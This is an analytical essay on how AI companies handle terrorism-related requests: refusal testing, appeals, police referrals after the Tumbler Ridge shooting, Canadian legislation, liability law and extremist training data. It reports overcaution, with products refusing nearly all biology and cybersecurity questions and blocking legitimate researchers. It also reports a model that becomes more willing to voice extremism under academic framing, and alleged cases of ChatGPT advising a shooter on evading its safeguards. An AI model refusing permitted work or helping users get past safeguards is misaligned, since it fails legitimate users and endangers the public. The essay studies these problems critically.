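Anthropic writes the policy and tests whether its model follows it. For longer conversations, its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The conversations are graded against criteria for each type of harm. In these tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 did worse on violent extremism than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Reviewers found the newer model slightly more willing to speak as an extremist after the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot had found a similar effect when testers claimed to be researchers.

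The simulated users in the long conversations are trying to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic does not describe a matching set of long conversations with honest users, so a model could do well by becoming suspicious of anyone who keeps asking about extremism, including historians, reporters and novelists.

The permitted requests in the short test are also meant to be clearly harmless. A model may answer all of them and still refuse many requests that are less clearly harmless, such as the one about the manifesto. Anthropic tests ambiguous requests too, but the two rates in the table do not include them.

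The size of a test limits how precisely it can measure a model's refusal rate. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes one of Anthropic's smaller tests, on elections, which has 300 requests that break the rules and 300 that do not, all based on patterns in real use. If a model refused none of the 300 permitted requests, its true refusal rate for such requests could still be as high as about 1 percent.

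Older models also had low refusal rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports a rate of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

#### Partial answers

The two tests treat partial answers differently. Anthropic deliberately grades the harmful set strictly. When the model declined to name a dose of an illegal drug but described how to inject it more safely, the answer could count as a failure because of the procedural detail.

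In the permitted set, a response counts as a refusal only when the model declines to engage. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a manifesto, and the model summarises the writer's childhood and grievances but leaves out the passage on why he chose his victims. This answer would apparently count as a success because the model engaged, even though it lacks what the court most needs. A better test would be to have a lawyer, historian or reporter judge whether the answer was adequate for their work.

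### Filters that the tests leave out

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it applies to real users' conversations, and those filters can make a very large difference. In the table, Fable 5 without the filters refused only 1 in 10,000 permitted requests. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a set of economically useful tasks, the system passed about 8 percent of them, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

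These figures show that a product can block many requests even when the model inside it refuses almost none. They do not measure the same thing, because the outside testers used different questions and a request passed to an older model still gets an answer.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocks by its biology filters by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Outside testers and paying scientists could tell the company about the problem. People who study extremism are a much smaller group of customers, so a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests about terrorism could go uncorrected for longer.

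Life scientists and cybersecurity specialists can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes. The company's policy lists no such programme for people who study or counter terrorism.

### What users report

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied refusals from the user's perspective. They first read the published rules of 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The rules, scattered over 44 web pages, described banned content at length but gave little detail on how to report a harmful answer or appeal a block.

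The researchers then analysed Reddit discussions about six of the tools, covering over a thousand posts according to a summary from the University of Chicago, where they work. Users generally agreed that the tools blocked obviously malicious requests. But fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes got different results. Explanations were generic, and appeals could be very slow. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and had stopped using the tool.

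The study is good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often, because people are more likely to post about a strange refusal than about an ordinary answer. It covered only creative tasks, so it left out factual questions, such as those a history student might ask. The researchers collected the rules in late 2024, several generations of models ago. None of the reported complaints was specifically about terrorism.

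The complaints are consistent with Anthropic's low refusal rates. If claude.ai users asked a million permitted questions on sensitive subjects and the model refused 0.34 percent of them, it would wrongly refuse 3,400, enough to account for many forum complaints.

### Appeals against a refused answer

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal the loss of an account, but they treat a single refused answer differently. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes an appeal only for people whose accounts Google has restricted. OpenAI invites appeals against mistakes in enforcing its policies but does not mention refused answers. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers with a feedback button or by email, and notes that being blocked does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Feedback may improve a later model, but it does not get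 the user an answer in time for a deadline.

Most people will reword the request or try another model, which is quicker than any appeal. However, all three companies ban attempts to get around their safeguards. A historian who rewords a refused question several times may look much like somebody testing the filter, and could put their account at risk. A company could reduce that danger by telling the user which part of the request caused the refusal, though this would also help people with bad intentions.

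### Why refusals leave so little trace

Human Rights Watch could count missing posts and videos because its own publications had linked to them, and the owners of closed Syrian channels could describe what they had lost. When an AI model refuses a request, there is no answer for anyone to link to or copy. Only the user sees the refusal, and a reporter working on a sensitive story has good reason not to publish the conversation.

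The harm from a refusal is also harder to demonstrate. A reporter may find the information elsewhere an hour later, or drop that line of inquiry without knowing what the answer would have contained. If the same request succeeds the next day, the refusal will look like a glitch. A shortage of well-known cases would therefore be weak evidence that refusals rarely hinder reporters or investigators.

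The companies are in a much better position to count refusals. Gao and colleagues note that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to American political campaigns before the 2024 election, so OpenAI can count refusals on a particular subject when it wants to. For terrorism, auditors would still have to judge a sample of the refused requests, because the total would include requests from both propagandists and students.

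Outsiders can test chatbots for wrongful refusals in a way they couldn't test YouTube's classifier. Anyone can send a chatbot the same permitted question a hundred times in Arabic and in English, compare how often it refuses, and publish the results. Nobody could keep uploading the lost Syrian films to YouTube to see which features triggered the classifier. It isn't entirely clear whether OpenAI allows such tests, because the company permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" but bans "unsolicited safety testing", and a test of wrongful refusals could count as either.

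## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police

Someone whom a service refuses or bans can still carry out an attack. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account for violating its rules on violence but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News reports describe a school shooting rather than terrorism, but a company that noticed a terrorist plot would also have to decide whether to tell the police.

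### What OpenAI knew and did

Just over two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for a referral. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic.

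The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this user's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The attacker, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Another 27 people were hurt. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

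Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in April, and 30 more followed in September. The province and the local school board sued on 21 September. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026), the South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon separates what OpenAI admits from what the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

| Question | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI notice? | Its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it | How specific the conversations were |
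| Why did it not tell the police? | It says the case fell short of its standard for a referral | Plaintiffs say safety staff recommended a report and managers chose only a ban. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved |
| How did ChatGPT respond to the user? | OpenAI has not published the conversations | Plaintiffs say the model accepted and reinforced violent thinking |
| Would a report have prevented the attack? | Unknown | Plaintiffs say OpenAI lost a chance to prevent it |

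The second row matters most for judging the referral rule. If staff saw a serious threat and managers overruled them, a better-worded rule might not have helped. The plaintiffs are asking for the conversations and OpenAI's internal records, which could show whether that happened. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone is a separate question. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company.

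In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that, in some of the conversations, ChatGPT had vividly described violence in a classroom and advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), so these claims also remain allegations.

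Two attackers in the spring of 2025 also reportedly used ChatGPT before their attacks. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April, and a teenager stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May. Neither is publicly known to have had an account that OpenAI flagged and banned before the attack. A better rule for referring users to the police helps only if the company has already noticed the user.

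### How OpenAI's referral rule changed

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI told users that it might refer a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism.

The company later loosened its criteria with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time for OpenAI to see a risk. In April 2026 OpenAI said that the more serious cases reviewed by its staff get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and that it notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

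O'Leary wrote that under the newer criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack came about eight months after the ban. OpenAI must now either read the word broadly or give more weight to other signs of danger. The claim is also easy to make now that the user's later actions are known. A fairer test would have reviewers apply the new criteria to a mix of old cases, including this one, without knowing the outcomes. It would also show how many harmless users OpenAI would refer to the police.

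O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. Her letter does not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had already banned. If the company applied the new criteria only to new cases, the June account could have met the standard for a referral without anyone reviewing it again.

The rule may also work less well in practice than on paper. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had warned about failures to report violent threats, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

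Other large developers do not appear to have published a comparably detailed rule. In the EU, the Article 14(5) duty to report threats to life almost certainly does not apply to private chats.

### What the referral counts show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It announced the number on 30 October without saying which countries were involved, how many cases led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

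ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4 million for every referral in that quarter. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Per quarter, that is roughly 300 times the number of its reports about violence. The two tasks differ a great deal. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, and hash matching can recognise known images but cannot identify a person who intends to kill.

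OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports, one of them about a farmer in Brazil. The 36-year-old was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

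The case shows that a chatbot company's warning can reach police in another country. If the plan was real, the warning may have saved a child. But the man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators may read a violent message differently if the replies show that the model suggested the idea or that the exchange was plainly fiction. The dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral is not one of the 200 from the third quarter.

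The total could rise because more users are dangerous, because OpenAI detects more of them, or because it has lowered its standard. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many cases staff reviewed, what share they referred, how often the police found a real threat, and how many people turned violent after OpenAI banned them without reporting them. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

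OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT. The model will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end a chat with somebody who keeps fixating on hurting another person. These changes may reduce the help an attacker gets, but, like a ban, they don't stop the attacker from acting.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Terrorist and violent extremist content is one of seven types of harmful content it covers, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of their services producing such content, and a new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

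The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) links one provision to Tumbler Ridge. Under that provision, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.

The bill would require social media companies to publish the criteria they use, "if any", for telling the police about a risk that somebody will kill or seriously hurt another person, but it does not itself require them to call the police. They would also have to tell the Commission how many reports they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, although the public version would leave out the circumstances. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, which quotes the text at length, finds that the bill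 applies largely the same transparency rules to chatbots. To Do Canada also lists openness about crisis-reporting thresholds among the chatbot companies' duties.

The words "if any" suggest that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. The government could set further rules about users who express violent intentions, possibly including a duty to report, but it has not yet done so.

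The bill probably would not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. The duty to break off applies when a user expresses an intention, and it is not publicly known whether this user did so or only described violent scenarios. Even if she had, ChatGPT would have directed her to a crisis service that she could ignore, and the police would still have known nothing. The publication duties might have helped indirectly, by letting officials and experts criticise OpenAI's standard before the attack.

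The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons debated it for three days in October and sent it to the heritage committee. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. During the debate, an opposition member cited the government's own estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

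Parliament has mostly debated a ban on social media accounts for people under 16 and the definition of hate speech. It seems to have scrutinized the rules on reports to the police much less, although the minister responsible mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee.

### Whether companies should report more users

The methods platforms developed for moderating terrorist content remove material that other people might see. Islamic State supporters lost their followers when Twitter banned them, but the conversations OpenAI flagged had no audience. The danger came from the user, and after OpenAI banned her, it could not see what she wrote until it found her second account.

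The best argument for reporting is that the company may be the only one that knows what a user has said in a private chat, whereas anyone watching the Christchurch broadcast could have alerted Facebook or the police. OpenAI's staff also can't resolve their doubts about a user by checking whether the user owns a gun or by speaking to the family. The police can do both, so waiting until the text alone proves a plan may mean reporting it too late.

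But the police can follow up only so many warnings. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wrote something alarming and OpenAI reported them all. The police would receive 8,000 tips a week, compared with about 15 now. Nearly all would be false alarms because real attackers are so rare, and officers sorting through them could miss a real threat.

Many of the people reported would be in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Some people in a crisis also say violent things about others. If they expect the police to visit, they may stop talking to the chatbot before it can direct them to help. Al-Sibai found users furious about OpenAI's policy, but that isn't evidence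 that any of them stopped talking to the chatbot, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect.

A mistaken report is also harder to correct than a mistaken ban. A banned user gets a notice and can appeal, but someone wrongly reported to police may not find out until officers arrive, and an appeal to OpenAI can't undo time spent in custody. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies from mentioning a police report when they notify a user about flagged content. That secrecy makes sense in a real investigation, but it prevents an innocent person from clearing up a misunderstanding early.

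Companies have their own reasons to hesitate. Jeong points out that a company can be accused of negligence if it stays silent and of breaching privacy if it reports. A company that searches for threats may also bear more responsibility than one that never looks, which would discourage companies from searching. Wide reporting could also push dangerous users towards open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see what they do.

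These objections are strong against forwarding every alarming message, but much weaker against the process OpenAI describes, in which trained people read the context and, at the latest rate, refer roughly 800 cases a year. The hardest cases fall in between, such as a user who repeatedly brings up shootings but names no target. OpenAI's old standard weighed against reporting such cases. After Tumbler Ridge, a lower standard with careful human review looks easier to defend, provided the company publishes enough about the results to show how often it is wrong.

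Another alternative to a ban, besides calling the police, is to alert someone close to the user. OpenAI already alerts parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. A relative may know at once whether a threat is serious, but may also be the target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and half-brother first, and the man in Brazil was accused of planning to kill his son.

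## How generated content differs from hosted content

A platform judges material users have already made, while an AI company also decides what its own model will write. Most of the differences in this table follow from that.

| | Hosted content | Generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | A fixed item, the same at every review | A new answer, which may differ each time somebody asks |
| Audience | Potentially anyone | Usually one person |
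| Value of matching copies | High, because people upload the same files again | Low for answers, higher for files that users upload |
| Context available | Account, caption, followers and patterns of sharing | The conversation, and sometimes the user's earlier ones |
| Who composed the words | The user, or somebody the user copied | The model, in response to the user |
| What a mistake leaves behind | A missing post, or a harmful one that others can find and report | A refusal or a harmful answer that only the user has seen |
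| Where refused users go | Other services, where they have to rebuild an audience | A reworded request, another chatbot or a model on their own computer |
| What outsiders can test before release | Very little, because nobody has uploaded the item yet | The model itself, if the developer gives them access |

Because a file does not change, a platform can apply its decision about one copy to every other copy. This saves work when the decision is correct, but it also spreads mistakes, as can happen through GIFCT's database. An AI model generates its answers when asked, so the company has no existing answer to put on a list. To stop a model from repeating a bad answer, the company has to change the model, its instructions or its filters, and then ask it many similar questions to see whether the change worked.

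A model's answer initially reaches only the user who asked for it, so a refusal protects people only if the answer would have helped that user do harm. Twitter's bans, by contrast, cut Islamic State supporters off from their followers. If a user publishes a recruitment post that a model wrote, the platform can still catch it, but no platform can intercept attack instructions that the user has already read. An AI company therefore has more reason to worry about a few dangerous instructions than about a much larger number of slogans.

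AI companies also lack some of the evidence that platforms relied on. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, explains that platforms often learned more from how users behaved than from what they wrote. A misinformation classifier could largely ignore a post's text and measure how quickly accounts were resharing it. A conversation between one user and one chatbot has no resharing to measure. But a long conversation can reveal far more about a person's intentions than a post does, if the company is willing to examine private messages.

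AI companies have the clear advantage of being able to test before release. Nobody could have tested Facebook on the Christchurch video before the attack, but a developer can test a model on thousands of requests about terrorism before any customer uses it. Developers largely decide for themselves whether to do this. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological or other weapons.

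### Published views on what carries over

*AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) recommended that AI companies adopt two practices from platforms: transparency reports and access for outside researchers. It also asked whether companies should report how often and why they reject users' requests. That question is still worth asking, because Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the refusal rates from its own tests, but neither figure shows how many real questions about terrorism its products refuse.

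Researchers may soon have a legal right to data in Europe, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to share it with them. As with the audits, it is unclear how much of ChatGPT this would cover.

Gahntz also describes a mistake that AI companies had already repeated. To prevent sexual images, the image generator Midjourney blocked requests containing words for reproductive anatomy, such as "cervix". Instagram made a similar error when it blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa.

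In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, propose that AI companies let users object to a false, hateful or harmful answer, get a reply and, in cases of severe harm, reach a person. They also recommend more human experts during wars and disasters, and real consultation with outsiders. They note that OpenAI's products were available in more than 150 countries, but its new advisory council on mental health had only one member from outside North America.

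The Board's cases support the proposal on complaints, since a user's appeal exposed Facebook's lost guidance on Abdullah Öcalan. However, Carozza and Nossel discuss only complaints about what a chatbot tells people. Their proposal would need to include complaints about refusals in order to catch a similar error in a chatbot.

They also don't want chatbots to regenerate material that a company has removed for good reason. A model can express the same claim in countless ways, so no AI company could guarantee that its chatbot won't.

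The criticism that chatbot rules are "paper-thin" is only partly fair. The critics compare Meta AI's policy of just over three pages with about 80 pages of rules for Meta's platforms, and they put OpenAI's guidelines at just over 1,000 words. But OpenAI's separate Model Spec already contained worked examples on extremism. Long rules can also be bad, as Meta's treatment of the word "shaheed" showed.

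Forum AI argues that platforms spent fifteen years on the wrong question: whether a post should stay up or come down. A chatbot developer can instead ask what a good answer would be. Forum AI therefore wants developers to put most of their effort into training the model's judgement. Checks on requests would mainly help the model understand the user's situation, and checks on answers would be a last resort.

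This approach suits many requests about terrorism. OpenAI's model answer to the request for a recruitment pamphlet, for example, is more useful than a plain refusal. But for the most dangerous requests, the company still has to decide whether to provide the instructions at all. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good answer, as ISD's analysts did about mildly sympathetic answers.

Anthropic's results also weaken the case for relying so heavily on training, because standing instructions alone prevented most of Fable 5.1's unsafe answers. Forum AI evaluates models' answers against criteria that experts help write, so it has a commercial interest in the approach it recommends.

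### Warnings shared between AI companies and platforms

When an AI company sees a user generate recruitment posts, it may not know where they end up, and a platform that sees hundreds of similar posts may not know who generated them. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends regular channels for AI companies and platforms to warn each other.

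Czerwinsky and Macdonald point to two existing groups that could help. GIFCT started a Signals Community of Practice in early 2026 to build a shared understanding of threats, and the Frontier Model Forum brings together leading AI developers but does not specialise in terrorism. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want contributions from researchers and people who work to prevent violence, who may know about small websites that would never join such a group.

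Heath makes a similar proposal, in which a central body would collect, check and share reports of misuse. GIFCT's database cannot currently do this because it records particular files, not the ways people misuse models. Heath runs an AI safety company and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so more work of this kind could benefit his business.

How useful or dangerous a warning from one company to another is depends on what it contains. A description of a propaganda campaign's slogans and style identifies nobody, and a platform can look for matching posts and judge them itself. A warning about a named user is much riskier because the company that receives it may have nothing to check, since the conversation that caused concern is on the sender's servers. If one chatbot wrongly flags a novelist, the novelist could lose accounts on several services.

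Companies could reduce this risk by starting with campaigns and by agreeing not to close an account solely because of another company's warning. They would also need a way to withdraw a mistaken warning and tell everyone who received it. GIFCT members rarely comment on one another's hashes, which suggests that companies will not do this unprompted.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald also recommend separate tests for different kinds of extremist. Jihadists, the far right, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for its own sake use different language and symbols, which a general test can miss. Ten requests for each combination of four such groups, the 26 misuses in Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot and the seven languages that Anthropic uses would total 7,280 requests per model. Software could send the requests quickly, but people who know each movement would have to write them and check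 the grading. They would also need to write matching legitimate requests, or developers might train models to refuse anything that mentions an extremist symbol.

### Liability for what users post

American platforms have been able to choose their own thresholds partly because courts rarely hold them responsible for users' posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. In most civil cases, a platform therefore faces little legal risk whether it leaves a post up or takes it down.

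Courts have applied this protection in terrorism cases. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested Hamas content to users, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A New York appeals court also sided with the platforms in 2025, in a case over the Buffalo shooting. The court warned that liability for recommendations would be effectively unlimited, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). But in 2024 a different federal appeals court allowed a suit against TikTok because its algorithm had recommended a dangerous challenge to a child.

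*Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, is often grouped with these decisions, but the Court did not decide it under Section 230. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the relatives had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to the attack. Islamic State had used the same services as everyone else, and the companies' algorithms had treated its posts like any others. In a companion case about YouTube, the Court declined to decide how far Section 230 reaches.

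The protection has since weakened in one respect. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt, a news site that supports the law, argues that Section 230's real value was that it ended bad cases as early as possible. Platforms may now have to spend more defending cases they eventually win.

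### Liability for what a model writes

Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, and a provider includes anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) points out that neither the user nor the chatbot is the only speaker. Under the law's wording, an AI company that shares authorship with the user seems to lose the protection, because partial responsibility is enough.

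Many lawyers think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it "almost certainly" does not, and Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested the same, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, also thinks it doesn't protect ChatGPT's own content, according to Reason. A 2023 Senate bill would have written this exclusion into law, but a senator blocked it.

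The legal scholar Jess Miers takes the opposite view, arguing that an answer depends on what the user asks for. The argument is fairly good when a model translates a leaflet that the user supplied. It is much weaker when someone asks how to carry out an attack, because the model provides everything that makes the answer dangerous.

Courts have seldom had to decide whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of advertisements, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The court later dismissed the case on other grounds. Quinn Emanuel finds that most chatbot cases rely instead on ordinary negligence, product liability and defamation law.

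Courts have reached different results in defamation cases over AI output. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because its warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the statements as fact. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his suit against Google, whose chatbot had allegedly invented sexual assault accusations against him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Techdirt reports that a Munich court went further and held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI search summaries because they were Google's own content.

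These rulings are an imperfect guide to terrorism cases because defamation requires a false statement, while instructions for an attack are most dangerous when they are accurate. A disclaimer that ChatGPT makes mistakes would therefore not protect the victims of an attack.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a closer case, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge let the case continue, finding that the company plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

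A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University could test whether that reasoning holds for an attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, says ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry it out. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. News4Jax's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports that the complaint argues in advance that Section 230 does not apply, because OpenAI created and trained the model.

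OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). There appears to be no ruling yet.

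*Taamneh* could help OpenAI even if Section 230 does not. Both cases raise a similar question about what the company knew, although the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal terrorism law that does not govern every claim. But a chatbot that writes an answer for one would-be attacker is much more involved than a platform that treats everyone's posts alike. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also have a stronger argument about what the company knew than the *Taamneh* plaintiffs did, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the attacker's account.

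#### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that because of OpenAI's misrepresentations and carelessness, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), these states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks.

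Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states rely on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This claim concerns the company's own statements, so it does not depend on who composed a particular answer. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

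The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such suits can change a product without a final ruling on who is responsible for its content. For example, Meta's August settlement with nearly every state required it to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children.

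If these cases succeed, AI companies will face a different incentive from the one Section 230 gave platforms. Refusing more requests would be the cheapest response, because a harmful answer could cost a company a great deal, while a historian who was wrongly refused would have little to sue over. Courts could limit this incentive by asking whether a company took reasonable care, as the Georgia court did, instead of treating every harmful answer as proof of fault.

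### Extremist documents in training data

AI companies can also remove extremist material from the text a model learns from, before the model exists. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) estimated how much of this material is in Dolma, an openly published collection of about 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of English text. Companies rarely publish their own training data, but much of Dolma comes from sources they commonly use.

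The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random and asked several language models to flag extremist ones under three definitions. Another model rechecked the flagged documents, and Mattheis, an expert on extremism, read 30 that passed both checks.

| What the 30 documents were | Number |
|---|---|
| Right-wing extremist, including two that called for violence | 9 |
| Left-wing extremist | 1 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
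| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 4 |
| An attempt to make extreme ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 |

About half of the documents examined contained extremist narratives or hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore estimate that roughly 100 of the 200,000 documents contained such material, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion documents would include 2.5 million with such material. Their more cautious estimate is hundreds of thousands, which allows for a tenfold overcount.

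The estimate depends heavily on how those 30 documents were classified. With a sample this small, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent. Excluding the six examples of hate speech and counting only extremist narratives would reduce the total by more than a third. The models may also have missed extremist documents, and nobody checked for this.

None of the 30 documents was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have kept it out of the data by removing content under official lists of terrorist groups, or that its absence may reflect where the text came from. A sample of 30 could easily miss a type of document that made up 5 percent of the flagged documents, and Dolma would not include the large amount of propaganda in Arabic.

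#### What filtering would remove

The study did not measure what would be lost by filtering, but its results allow a rough estimate. Removing everything that passed both automated checks would delete only about 1 document in 1,000, but if the 30 documents are typical, about 13 percent of those deleted would be news reports. Across Dolma, that could be more than 600,000 news reports, perhaps a significant share of what the collection contains about terrorism.

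A model trained without this material might know less about how extremist groups talk, which could make it worse at helping researchers or recognising propaganda for a platform. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that language models already struggle to identify fringe political positions because they have seen few examples. Blocking whole websites would also be imprecise, since most of the clearly extremist sites in the sample supplied only one document each, and many other documents were comments on ordinary sites.

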